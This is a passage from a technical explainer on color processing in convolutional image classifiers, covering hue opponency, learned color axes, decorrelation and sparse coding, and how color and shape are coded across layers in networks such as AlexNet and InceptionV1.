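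A constructed unit V adds the outputs of two earlier units. One detects darkness and outputs 0.5 for black and 0 for anything much lighter. The other detects red and outputs 1 for red and 0 for black, grey and green.

| Image | Darkness unit | Red unit | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit V responds to things that are dark or red. With a black baseline it counts as hue-opponent, because red raises its response and green lowers it. But green lowers it only because green is lighter than black, and mid-grey lowers it just as much. With a grey baseline, V would be non-opponent. Black is therefore a good baseline for first-layer units but a risky one for later layers, where units can respond to darkness itself. Harris and colleagues warn that their counts for the deepest layer they tested, the second after the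 bottleneck, may not apply to opponency more generally.

Another limit is that simple images may not excite later units. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested this in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-34. Physiologists often locate a cell's receptive field by moving a bar around a screen. Fu did the same with 33,984 black or white bars that varied in length, width, angle and position, and combined the bars that excited each unit into a map of its receptive field. For comparison, Fu made a second map by taking the photographs that excited the unit most and tracing its response to them back to the pixels.

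In AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal positions of the excitatory regions' centers had a correlation of 0.81 between the two maps, compared with 0.56 for the inhibitory regions. Both correlations fell in later layers, and VGG-16 showed a similar decline. In ResNet-18, the correlations rose and fell from layer to layer without a clear trend, which Fu thought might be due to the connections that let signals skip layers.

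The main problem was that bars excited the units weakly. No AlexNet unit responded as strongly to its best bar as to its best photograph. For most units, the response to the best black or white bar was less than half the average response to the top ten photographs, and many units did not respond positively to any bar.

Fu added bars in red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta on a grey background, chosen so that the response would come mostly from the bar. One unit in AlexNet's third layer prefers a magenta spot near the middle of its receptive field. The black and white bars had put its receptive field on the wrong side, and the colored bars corrected this. But across whole layers, the agreement between the maps declined with depth almost as before. Fu also scored each unit's color sensitivity by how much its response changed after swapping the red, green and blue channels of photographs.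 Units with high scores tended to respond more to colored bars, but the score did not predict how well black and white bars located the receptive field. Fu suggests that many later units need a particular combination of color, texture and shape.

Weak responses are less of a problem in Harris and colleagues' test for opponency than in finding a receptive field, because their rules depend only on the direction of the response. In their CIFAR-10 networks, almost every unit responded to some grating. Unresponsive units are a greater risk in larger networks such as AlexNet, where a later unit's color preferences might have no effect unless an object is present. Such a unit would not respond to plain fields even if it strongly opposed orange and blue within its preferred shape. Flachot and Gegenfurtner avoid this problem by recoloring photographs, which keeps the shape, but they start from images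 that already excite the unit.

The choice of baseline also matters in a larger network. Fu's inputs run from −1 for black to 1 for white, so an all-zero image is mid-grey. In a network with this input range, the all-zero baseline of Harris and colleagues is the grey baseline, and nearly every first-layer unit that varies with hue counts as opponent against it before the rectifier.

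## Which color axes are learned, and why

Color-opponent units in trained networks favor a few color pairs, although in principle they could oppose any two colors. This may be partly because some color differences in the photographs are larger or more useful than others. The RGB format may also contribute, since a first-layer filter can only add and subtract the three channels it receives.

### Two color directions in AlexNet

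Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, measured the color preferences of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters. Because training is partly random, copies of the network learn different filters, so the researchers trained 34 copies on ImageNet and added an existing trained one, for a total of 3,360 filters.

Two angles describe each filter's preferred color direction. The elevation measures how much the filter depends on brightness. A filter at 0° responds only to color, one at 90° only to brightness, and one at 45° equally to both. The azimuth gives the hue. The axes for these angles come from a principal component analysis of the pixels in the training images. A filter with weights on red alone has an elevation of about 35° and counts as a color filter, while one that adds red and green equally is at about 55° and counts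 as a luminance filter.

The filters fell into two groups of roughly equal size, one responding mostly to color and the other mostly to light and dark. The color filters tended to lie along two perpendicular axes, at azimuths of 0°–180° and 90°–270°, which are the color axes of the training images. Flachot and Gegenfurtner compared these directions to the two along which color cells in the primate thalamus respond. According to Flachot, however, the distribution is broad, and the two axes are visible only when the filters of all 35 networks are pooled.

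AlexNet's early layers have two separate streams because its designers split the network across two graphics processors. In 32 of 35 networks, the color and luminance filters were divided between the streams more than expected by chance, and in many the division was nearly complete. Networks with a cleaner division were slightly more accurate (correlation 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than 0.5% across all 35, so the division matters little for performance. A later analysis, *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, describes a red-preferring filter in one stream of a two-stream AlexNet with a color index of 0.994 and an orientation index of 0.027, and a filter in the other stream with a color index of 0.001 and an orientation index of 0.77.

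The colored disks that excited late units only weakly also come from this study. Responses to color were lower on average in the higher layers, but the response to colored disks relative to grey ones rose sharply in the last convolutional layer.

### Decorrelating red, green and blue

The usual explanation for these axes is efficient coding. Simoncelli and Olshausen trace the idea to Attneave (1954) and Barlow (1961), who proposed that the statistics of the environment shape the responses of sensory neurons. The red, green and blue values of a photograph rise and fall together, so three units that each copied one channel would send nearly the same signal. A more efficient code gives each unit information that the others do not carry.

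A constructed example shows where this leads. Suppose each channel has a variance of 1, and the channels have these correlations:

| | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| G | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

Call this matrix C. Principal component analysis looks for directions v that C only stretches, so that Cv = λv. Signals along these directions are uncorrelated, and λ is the variance of each. The direction (1, 0, −1), which is R − B, is one of them:

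C · (1, 0, −1) = (1 − 0.9, 0.95 − 0.95, 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 · (1, 0, −1)

The other two are at right angles to it, so they have the form (1, g, 1). The first row of C then gives λ = 1.9 + 0.95g, and the second gives λg = 1.9 + g. Substituting for λ yields 0.95g² + 0.9g − 1.9 = 0, so g is 1.02 or −1.97.

| Direction | Variance | Share of the total | Colors at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.02, 1) | 2.87 | 95.6% | light and dark |
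| (1, 0, −1) | 0.10 | 3.3% | orange and blue |
| (1, −1.97, 1) | 0.03 | 1.1% | magenta and green |

The color names describe the colors reached by moving away from mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Raising red and lowering blue by 0.5 gives (1, 0.5, 0), an orange, and the reverse gives (0, 0.5, 1), a slightly greenish blue.

Real photographs give almost the same axes. ChainerCV, a computer vision library, lists the principal components of ImageNet's pixels as (0.57, 0.58, 0.58), (0.72, 0.00, −0.69) and (0.40, −0.81, 0.42), with variances of 0.2175, 0.0188 and 0.0045. The two color components therefore account for about 10% of the variance, more than in the constructed example. These values imply correlations of about 0.90 between red and green, 0.90 between green and blue, and 0.77 between red and blue.

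The library includes these values because AlexNet's training recipe shifts the color of each image by a random amount along the same three axes. These shifts are unlikely to be large enough to explain why the filters cluster around the axes. With the original noise setting, a typical shift is 5.5 grey levels (out of 255) along the light–dark axis, about 0.5 along orange–blue and 0.1 along magenta–green.

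Decorrelation alone does not determine the axes. In the constructed example, R + B, R − G and G − B are also uncorrelated with one another, although their directions are not at right angles. Principal component analysis excludes this set because it requires perpendicular axes, but a network has no obvious reason to learn perpendicular filters. In Flachot and Gegenfurtner's color space, filters that computed R − G and G − B would lie near the 60° and 120° axes. The observed peaks, at 0° and 90°, fit the principal components better.

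Opponency by itself is weak evidence for this account, and the particular pairs of opposed colors are more informative. When all channels rise and fall together, the first principal component has only positive weights, so any component orthogonal to it must mix positive and negative weights. Principal component analysis would therefore find opposed colors in almost any set of photographs.

The decorrelation account also fits the deeper layers only partly. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) found that the early layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 had units for a wide range of hues, but that preferences narrowed with depth toward a single blue–orange axis. ImageNet's colors vary most along this axis, which is similar to the bluish–orangish axis that Rafegas and Vanrell found in the second layer of VGG-M. Decorrelation doesn't explain why later layers would drop the magenta–green axis. They may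 do so because colors vary less along it or because it is less useful for recognizing objects.

### The same calculation on natural scenes

Vision scientists decorrelated color signals long before anyone applied this analysis to classifiers. They used the responses of the eye's three types of cone, the cells that detect color, which are most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Buchsbaum and Gottschalk (1983) showed with model stimuli that decorrelating these responses could produce one brightness channel and two opponent channels, blue–yellow and red–green.

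Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, photographed 12 natural scenes, mostly of foliage in Maryland and around Brisbane, at 43 wavelengths each, and calculated how strongly each cone type would respond at 196,608 pixels. After they took logarithms of the responses and subtracted each image's mean, principal component analysis gave axes very close to L + M + S, L + M − 2S and L − M. The standard deviations along these axes were in the ratio 47 : 9.8 : 1.

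These color axes differ from those of RGB images because the cones' sensitivities overlap differently from those of the RGB channels. L and M cones are sensitive to nearly the same wavelengths, so one axis compares S with L and M together, and the other, L − M, varies very little. In RGB images, red and blue are the least correlated pair, so the main color axis compares them, and the second compares green with red and blue together. The axes that decorrelation produces therefore depend on the sensor as well as the scene.

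Ruderman and colleagues then repeated the analysis on patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Each patch has 27 values, so there are 27 axes, and each can be drawn as a small color picture. The method allowed a picture to mix the three color axes, but almost every one was a spatial pattern in just light and dark, just blue and yellow, or just red and green. These filters were nearly separable, like A, B and C in the earlier examples and unlike D, which blends color with brightness. The split between color and luminance filters in AlexNet looks much the same.

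Principal component analysis only removes correlations between signals. Independent component analysis aims for the stricter condition that the signals be as independent as possible, and its directions need not be at right angles. Wang, Cottrell and Kanan (2015), cited by Harris and colleagues, applied independent component analysis to natural images in two stages. The first stage produced dark–light, yellow–blue and red–green edge detectors. So learned filters can have opposed colors without labels or a classification task.

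### Rare strong colors and a sparse code

Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) show in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* that pixel colors do not follow a bell curve in every direction, so decorrelation misses some of their structure. They combined five datasets into 503 images of natural scenes, with more than 225 million pixels, and simulated the cone responses. They left out images with man-made objects because people choose the colors of those objects.

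Their principal components matched those of Ruderman and colleagues. They then rescaled the three axes to have equal variance. Any rotation of the rescaled axes is equally decorrelated, so correlations can no longer be used to choose one set of color axes over another. The distribution of the rescaled colors still differed by direction. Most pixels were near grey, but strong colors were much more common than a bell curve predicts. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common, was 27.0 along L − M, 4.3 along the axis that compares S with L and M, and −0.6 for light and dark. Strong colors were also more common in some directions than in the opposite ones.

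Belsten and colleagues fitted a sparse code to this distribution. It represents each color x as a sum of a few learned directions aᵢ, with strengths sᵢ that cannot be negative, by minimizing

E = ½ ‖x − Σ aᵢsᵢ‖² + λ Σ sᵢ

The first term of E penalizes errors in reconstructing the color, and the second penalizes the total strength used. With six directions, the model learned red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. The four colors are the "unique hues", which people tend to see as pure rather than as mixtures. With five directions, the model learned no separate green, and with seven, black split into a brownish dark and a bluish dark. Rotating the four color directions of the six-direction model increased E, so these hues suit the data better than neighboring hues do, at least under the model's assumptions.

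The strengths of opposed colors turned out to be mutually exclusive: red and green were never active together, nor were blue and yellow, or black and white. Nothing in the formula requires this. A linear projection followed by a rectifier, which is what a first-layer convolutional unit computes, does not have this property when the two directions are not exactly opposite. Here is a constructed example with two color dimensions and a yellowish-orange color at x = (0.3, −0.9):

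| Unit | Direction | Linear projection with rectifier | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Yellow | (0, −1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Blue | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The projection treats each unit separately. Green overlaps with yellow, so an orange that contains a lot of yellow excites the green unit as much as the red one. The sparse code chooses all the strengths together. Red at 0.3 and yellow at 0.9 already reproduce the color with a total strength of 1.2. Using an amount g of green would require 0.8g more red to cancel it and 0.6g less yellow, so the total would be 1.2 + 1.2g. Any green makes the code less sparse, so its strength stays at zero. (The table ignores a small shrinkage that the penalty causes.)

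The projection also has regions where only one unit responds, and because that unit outputs a single number, many different colors produce the same output. Raising the threshold would reduce the overlap between red and green but enlarge these regions. In the sparse code, units for neighboring hues respond together, so an orange activates the red and yellow units in proportions that identify it.

The model therefore explains why particular hues become basic and why opposed hues exclude each other, neither of which follows from decorrelation. It does not explain the units in classifiers, because it treats each pixel separately, uses human cones instead of RGB, and involves no object recognition. Its strengths also depend on repeated interaction between units, whereas units within a convolutional layer do not interact. A later layer could approximate the effect with negative weights, as InceptionV1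 seems to do when one center-surround unit inhibits others with similar hues. Belsten and colleagues did not examine a trained network, however.

### Green and magenta in small networks

Harris and colleagues used the tuning curves of their small CIFAR-10 networks to find the hues that most excited and most inhibited each unit. In networks with random weights, both were usually among red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, the six hues at which every color channel is at its maximum or minimum. Training made green and magenta more common and the other four less common, and green–magenta became the main opponent axis in the bottleneck layer.

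The preference for those six hues arises because moving around the hue circle at full saturation changes only one channel at a time. A linear unit's response therefore changes linearly between neighboring hues in the list and must peak at one of the six. A color and its complement sum to white, so their responses have a fixed sum, and the hue that most excites a linear unit is always the complement of the one that most inhibits it. The test can therefore only classify such a unit as red–cyan, yellow–blue or magenta–green.

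This affects how to read the green–magenta result. The table gives the responses of three constructed linear units, with their total weights on red, green and blue:

| Total weights | Red | Yellow | Green | Cyan | Blue | Magenta | Recorded axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1, −1.1) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | yellow–blue |
| (1.1, −0.1, −1) | 1.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1 | 0.1 | red–cyan |
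| (1, −2, 1) | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | magenta–green |

The first two units are almost identical and both lie close to the orange–blue axis, but the test assigns them to different pairs. The third lies on the magenta–green axis, and small changes to its weights would not change its assigned pair. If half of a network's units lay near each of the two axes, the test would classify about 50% as magenta–green and 25% as each of the other two pairs. A magenta–green majority is therefore compatible with Flachot and Gegenfurtner's two axes, and does not show that few units are tuned to orange and blue.

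Some units preferred hues between red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, responding most to orange-red or to a hue between cyan and blue. They were most common in networks with a wide bottleneck, especially those with few later layers. A linear unit cannot respond most to an in-between hue, so these units must combine the color channels nonlinearly. In networks with a narrow bottleneck, most opponent units just compared channels. Deeper networks also had more units excited by blue and inhibited by yellow, red or green.

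### Changing the images and the encoding

To separate the influence of the photographs from that of the RGB format, Harris and colleagues trained new networks on altered versions of CIFAR-10.

One experiment rotated the hue of every pixel by 90°, so that reds became yellow-green and greens became blue. The angle matters because a rotation of 120° would only swap the channels, and the network would learn the same filters with the channel labels exchanged. A 90° rotation instead changes how the colors of the photographs line up with the channels.

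The peak at orange-red moved by exactly 90°, to green, so that preference comes from the photographs. The larger peaks, originally at green and magenta, moved instead to the RGB extremes nearest their rotated positions. Rotating green by 90° gives a hue of 210°, halfway between cyan and blue, but the peaks stayed at the extremes. The photographs therefore influence which channels a unit compares, while the encoding and the linear arithmetic restrict its peak to one of six hues.

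Another experiment used images converted to CIELAB, which describes a color by its lightness and its positions on a green–red axis and a blue–yellow axis. The layers had nearly the same proportions of opponent units as with RGB, and these units were again concentrated in narrow bottlenecks. Opponency is easy to obtain in CIELAB, since a single weight on the green–red channel makes a unit respond in opposite ways to red and green. This explains the drop in opponency after the bottleneck less well, because units there receive signals that also make opponency easy. The drop is good evidence that the pattern across layers does not depend on RGB.

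The preferred hues changed with CIELAB input. Networks with random weights favored the extremes of the CIELAB channels. After training, most units were most excited or inhibited by green or blue, instead of green or magenta. Some units preferred orange-red or cyan-blue, as with RGB. These two hues appear with both encodings and change with the photographs, so they are the best candidates for preferences that the photographs alone determine. The more common pairs depend on both the photographs and the encoding.

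In the third experiment, randomly shuffling the channels removed most color opponency. These networks were generally less accurate than those trained on normal color images, and some were less accurate than networks trained on greyscale.

This result is hard to explain with efficient coding. Shuffling the channels of the constructed images would make all three correlations equal to their average, about 0.93. The light–dark axis would still have a variance of 2.87, and every color direction perpendicular to it would have a variance of 0.067. No pair of colors would be favored, but the best decorrelated code would still have one brightness signal and two color differences. If decorrelation were enough to produce opponent units, they should have survived the shuffling.

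Harris and colleagues think the networks need opponent units to identify colors consistently. A signal for red minus green helps to recognize a fire engine only if fire engines are usually red. In shuffled images, the sign of that difference is uninformative, although its size still shows that the color changes at an edge. The low color opponency in their house-number networks is consistent with this explanation. In these classifiers, image statistics may influence which colors the units compare, but do not seem to be enough to make the units opponent.

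## Whether color and shape are coded separately across layers

A classifier has to combine color with shape somewhere between the pixels and the output, because red is evidence for a fire engine mainly when it comes with the shape of a truck. This can start in the first layer, where Filter B responds to red beside green only when the red is on the left. Its response therefore depends on both the colors and the direction of the edge. But researchers have reported that early layers keep color and shape almost entirely separate, and that the two mix only deeper in the network.

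Both claims can be true because one is about whether a single unit's response depends on color, shape or both, while the other is about whether all the units of a layer together represent the differences between colors in the same way for every shape.

### Single units and whole layers

Three constructed layers show how color and shape can be coded separately or jointly. Each layer has two units and receives images of vertical or horizontal bars in red, yellow or blue. In the "separate" layer, one unit's response depends only on the bar's color, and the other unit outputs 1 for any vertical bar. In the "matched" layer, one unit responds only to vertical bars and the other only to horizontal bars, and both have the same color preferences. The "mismatched" layer is the same except that its horizontal unit prefers blue to yellow.

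| Layer | Vertical bar in red, yellow, blue | Horizontal bar in red, yellow, blue | Color distances, vertical | Color distances, horizontal | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 1), (0.8, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0.8, 0), (0, 0) | 0.2, 1, 0.8 | 0.2, 1, 0.8 | 1 |
| Matched | (1, 0), (0.8, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 0.8), (0, 0) | 0.2, 1, 0.8 | 0.2, 1, 0.8 | 1 |
| Mismatched | (1, 0), (0.8, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 1, 0.8 | 1, 0.2, 0.8 | −0.85 |

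Each pair in brackets gives the responses of the two units. The distances are, in order, between red and yellow, red and blue, and yellow and blue.

No unit in the separate layer depends on both color and shape, while every unit in the matched and mismatched layers does. But the distances between colors follow the same pattern in the separate and matched layers, where red is close to yellow and far from blue on both vertical and horizontal bars. In the mismatched layer, red is close to yellow on a vertical bar but close to blue on a horizontal one.

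Comparing distances also misses a difference between the separate and matched layers. Suppose a later unit learns to detect red from vertical bars alone. With the separate layer, it would rely on the color unit and so detect red horizontal bars too, whereas with the matched layer it would rely on the vertical unit and miss every horizontal bar. Adding the two matched units gives a color signal that works for both angles, but a network would need examples of both angles to learn this.

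### Fifty objects in twelve colors

Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, compared color distances across whole layers in five ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a shallow recurrent network modeled on the brain areas that primates use to recognize objects. They sampled six to nine layers from each network.

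The stimuli were based on 50 objects, chosen from pictures of 540 so that AlexNet's second-to-last layer represented them as differently as possible. Each object appeared in 12 hues, evenly spaced around a color wheel and equal in average luminance and saturation, so that a network could not tell the colors apart by brightness alone. Each object had one version that kept its internal texture and another that was a single-color silhouette showing only its outline.

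For each layer, the analysis has four steps:

1. Record the layer's responses to one object in all 12 colors.
2. Correlate the responses for every pair of colors. This gives 66 numbers, which describe how similar the layer's responses to the different colors are for that object.
3. Correlate the 66 numbers for one object with the 66 numbers for another.
4. Average the result over all 1,225 pairs of objects.

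An average near 1 means that the relations among the colors hardly change from object to object. Taylor and Xu call this kind of coding orthogonal or independent, and they call coding with a lower average interactive.

In the first layer, the average was above 0.98 in all five networks and above 0.99 in all but AlexNet. It fell from the middle layers onward in every network, for both textured objects and silhouettes. The fall started before the fully connected layers, and in AlexNet, VGG-19 and CORnet-S it started several sampled layers before them. It was steeper for textured objects than for silhouettes in every network except GoogLeNet, so internal texture usually adds to the interaction between color and shape, but an outline is enough to produce it.

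The average also fell when Taylor and Xu repeated the analysis with plain bars at 12 angles, which all cover the same area and belong to no object category, so the choice of objects does not explain the fall. The results changed little when they used Euclidean distance instead of correlation in the second step, or when they calibrated the colors in a space based directly on RGB. The RGB calibration matters because colors that are equally bright to a person may differ in brightness to a network. When they shuffled the color labels separately for each object, the average dropped to almost exactly zero in every layer they checked.

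Taylor and Xu tested whether the relations among colors vary with the object in deeper layers because those layers respond only weakly to color, so that small disturbances scramble the similarities. They measured how far apart the 12 colors of an object were in each layer. The distances grew through most of AlexNet and shrank overall in VGG-19, yet the relations among colors came to depend on the object in both. Untrained networks had the weakest color signals and the most consistent relations among colors, the opposite of what we would expect if weak responses were the cause.

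#### Why the first layer scores so high

The first-layer result is less surprising than it looks. Before the rectifier, a first-layer unit only multiplies and adds, so the layer's response to a silhouette in a uniform color (R, G, B) on a white background is

r = r₀ + R·p₁ + G·p₂ + B·p₃

Here r₀ is the contribution of the background and the biases, and each p is the pattern of responses that the silhouette's shape produces through one color channel. Changing the color changes only the proportions of the three patterns, so the distance between any two colors depends on the patterns' sizes and overlaps. These should be similar for most objects, because the same filters pass over the inside of every silhouette.

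Random filters should therefore also give a high first-layer average. In Taylor and Xu's untrained AlexNet, the relations among colors were very similar across objects in the first layer. The high first-layer average is weak evidence that training separates color from shape, but the steep fall in later layers depends on training.

#### What training contributes

Taylor and Xu also ran 100 copies each of AlexNet and ResNet-50 with random weights. The average still fell with depth, but much less than in the trained versions. A small part of the interaction therefore comes from the architecture, and the rest comes from object recognition training.

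The interaction between color and shape does not require a network to learn the usual colors of objects, such as yellow for bananas. Taylor and Xu tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that an object's color no longer helped to identify it. The fall was as steep as in the ordinary ResNet-50 for silhouettes and slightly steeper for textured objects. Color can still mark the edges of a shape in a repainted photograph, which may be one reason this network still combines color and shape.

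The interaction does not require a separate unit for each of the 600 combinations of 50 objects and 12 colors in this test. Taylor and Xu suggest that units could instead respond to varied mixtures of colors and shapes. They also compared greyscale versions of the objects and found that objects with similar shapes had only slightly more similar relations among their colors. An object's shape is therefore a poor predictor of how a deep layer represents its colors.

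### Color and orientation in the same units

A 2018 study by Rafegas and Vanrell seems to contradict the first-layer result. They examined several color-selective units in the first and last convolutional layers of a network and found the units sensitive to both color and orientation. They concluded that color and shape are entangled at every stage.

Taylor and Xu point out that this finding is about single units, which can mix color and shape while the layer as a whole treats every shape alike. This happens if the layer has matching sets of units for different colors and angles, as in the constructed matched layer. InceptionV1's color-contrast units are close to this arrangement because they repeat the same pattern at many angles and in many hues. ZFNet's first layer also mixes edge and color information.

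The 2018 study also found that color-selective units mostly prefer coarse patterns, while other units prefer a range from coarse to fine. Objects whose patterns differ in fineness might therefore excite different mixtures of color and achromatic units, which alone could make the relations among colors vary between objects. The oriented bars differ only in angle and contain the same spatial frequencies. The interaction still grew with depth for the bars, so differences in fineness can explain at most part of it.

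In deeper layers, the evidence from single units agrees with the evidence from whole layers. In Rafegas and Vanrell's 2017 account, early opponent axes are followed by finer hue sampling and then, in deep layers, by a third level where units respond to color together with shape. Their examples are parts of objects (a car wheel), whole shapes (a face) and objects in their surroundings (an object surrounded by blue sky).

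The deepest level is hard to establish from top images alone. A unit whose top images all show an object against blue sky may need both the object and the sky, or it may respond to the blue region alone, which usually has an object in front of it in photographs. Recoloring the sky or removing the object would separate these cases. Taylor and Xu's images avoid the problem because every object appears in every color.

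### Color on its own branch

Some networks keep color units and achromatic units in separate groups that do not exchange signals. AlexNet did this by accident in 2012. Its two branches, one for each graphics processor, were not connected until after the second layer, and black-and-white Gabor filters formed on one branch and broad color filters on the other.

According to *Branch Specialization*, the same division appears consistently in retrained copies of AlexNet. It also appears in other architectures with the first few layers split in two, and in networks trained on Places, a set of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. Voss and colleagues suggest that training reinforces small initial differences. If the second layer of a branch uses color slightly more, training favors more color units in that branch's first layer, which makes color more useful to the second layer.

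They also suspected that the separation exists in networks without branches. To test this, they took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1 and used singular value decomposition to find the main pattern of connections between units. The strongest pattern separated color units from black-and-white ones, both in a version trained on ImageNet and in one trained on Places. First-layer color units and Gabor filters therefore tend to feed different second-layer units, even though nothing prevents them from mixing.

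Spatial frequency seemed to be the second strongest pattern. Voss and colleagues predicted from this that a network with more than two branches would also divide its units by spatial frequency, and they tested this by training a small network with four branches. One branch specialized in fine black-and-white patterns, another in medium patterns that were mostly black and white, a third in medium color patterns and the last in coarse color patterns. This fits the prediction, but they tested only one network and describe the result cautiously.

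#### Branches inside InceptionV1

In InceptionV1's mixed3a, the branch with 5 × 5 filters specializes in color, and especially in telling color from black and white. It has only 32 of the layer's 256 units, but it contains all nine units that compare black and white with color. If the nine units were scattered at random, the probability of this would be

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

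Voss and colleagues put the probability at less than 1 in 10⁸. In mixed3b, the 5 × 5 branch has 96 of the 480 units but contains all 30 curve-related units. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰.

They calculated these probabilities after seeing where the units were, which makes a striking result easier to find. But even if they had looked at several hundred combinations of family and branch, the probability of getting a result like the one in mixed3a by chance would be only about one in a million.

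Filter size is a more serious alternative explanation, because the branch that specializes also has the largest filters, and comparing a colored area with a grey one may need a wide view. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with similar features, yet the 5 × 5 branch contains color units in one and curve units in the other. Filter size alone would not predict this difference. In AlexNet, the two first-layer branches have filters of the same size, so size cannot have caused the division between them. Training a version of InceptionV1 with equal filter sizes in every branch would settle the question for that network.

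The separation is harder to see in later layers. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues found dozens of small clusters of units instead of one overall division, and they were not confident that the clusters were more than noise. In InceptionV1, the 5 × 5 branch of mixed4a appears to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. More recently, Bozoukov found examples of specialization in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, in the 5 × 5 branch and in one 1 × 1 branch.

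### Hue categories in the final layer

De Vries and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, found that a classifier's last layer has a general signal for colors such as red and blue, not just signals for the colors of particular objects. This general signal divides the hue circle into categories.

De Vries and colleagues replaced the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained only the new layer. It sorted pictures of the word "color", printed on grey in hues from a few narrow bands. They then tested it on the whole hue circle to see where it switched from one class to the next, and repeated the process with the training bands shifted slightly each time. They trained 900 output layers, with between four and nine bands.

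De Vries and colleagues found that most borders between the network's color classes stayed roughly in place when the training bands moved, and that the borders gathered at seven hues. If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, the borders would have moved with the bands. The researchers measured how far they had to shift one set of results to match another. The distribution of shifts overlapped by 74% with that of a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with a simulation in which the borders moved freely. The original network was therefore closer to the categorical case but significantly different from both. Ten people, including two of the study's authors, matched colors in a similar experiment on a tablet, and their borders largely agreed with the network's.

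De Vries and colleagues found similar color-category borders when they attached the new classifier to earlier parts of the network, from the first convolutional layer and its pooling onward, although the border between cyan and blue became much stronger in later layers. Grouping the saturated hues in ImageNet into seven clusters gave many of the same borders, so the colors of the photographs probably explain part of the pattern.

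The object-recognition task still seems to influence what information reaches the end of the network. A ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones had some stable borders, but they did not divide the hue circle as orderly. Training with randomly shifted hues also removed the order. A network with random weights gave noisy results that followed the hue circle and tended somewhat toward fixed borders, so the architecture may contribute a little. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNet V2 and DenseNet gave broadly the same result as the ResNet, but VGG-19 did not, perhaps because its small filters favor edges over colored surfaces.

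One of their experiments combined color with shape. They retrained the output layer to recognize 14 kinds of hand-drawn object, such as apples, ducks and sailboats, each filled with hues from one narrow band. Two objects shared each color category, so the output layer also had to use shape to tell them apart. They reassigned the colors 100 times, then recolored the drawings with hues from the whole hue circle. Accuracy for an object stayed high within the category of its training color and in most cases dropped steeply outside it.

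#### A stable color signal in a mixed layer

The constructed layers show how the fixed borders, which held for printed words and filled drawings, can be compatible with Taylor and Xu's finding that a deep layer represents color differently for each object. Suppose a single layer of four units combines the two units of the separate layer with the two units of the mismatched layer. The color distances are then 0.28, 1.41 and 1.13 for vertical bars and 1.02, 1.02 and 1.13 for horizontal ones, and their correlation is only 0.28. But the layer still contains a unit that signals color in the same way for both bars, and a new output layer could learn to use only that unit.

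Taylor and Xu's average covers every unit in a layer, so it can be low even if a few units carry a consistent color signal. De Vries and colleagues' method finds such a signal if one exists, but does not show how much of the layer contributes to it. The studies share several networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, so the two measures could be compared directly on the same layer.

### Color and shape in newer networks

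Work from 2025 and 2026 examines the final outputs or single units of newer networks and does not compare color and shape coding from layer to layer, so it neither confirms nor overturns the pattern that Taylor and Xu found. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) report the closest result on whole representations in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They studied embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces to summarize an image, and asked what lets a simple classifier recognize combinations it has never seen.

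Their main mathematical result is that, under certain conditions, the embeddings must be additive. For color and shape, this means

z(color, shape) = u(color) + v(shape)

The changes that color and shape make to z must also be at right angles to each other. This assumes, among other conditions, a linear classifier that gives the right answer for every combination, and the same answers whichever permitted training set it learned from. With two colors and two shapes, each permitted set contains three of the four combinations. For example, a classifier might learn from red vertical, red horizontal and blue vertical bars, and then have to recognize a blue horizontal one.

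In an additive code, the embedding of the missing combination follows from the others:

z(blue, horizontal) = z(blue, vertical) + z(red, horizontal) − z(red, vertical)

The separate layer passes this test because (0, 1) + (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, 0), its actual response to a blue horizontal bar. In the matched layer, the corresponding sum gives (−1, 1), but the actual response is again (0, 0). Additivity is therefore a stricter requirement than equal color distances, and a layer could score 1 on Taylor and Xu's measure without being additive.

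Uselis and colleagues found that embeddings in CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model of images and text) and DINO are partly additive: each is roughly a sum of parts for different concepts, and those parts are nearly at right angles. Models with more of this structure were better at recognizing unseen combinations. So the final representations of large vision models keep different properties at least partly separate, with less interaction than Taylor and Xu's results for deep layers might suggest. But partial additivity still allows considerable interaction, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions and DINO without labels, rather than from object categories. The concepts studied also cover much more than color and shape.

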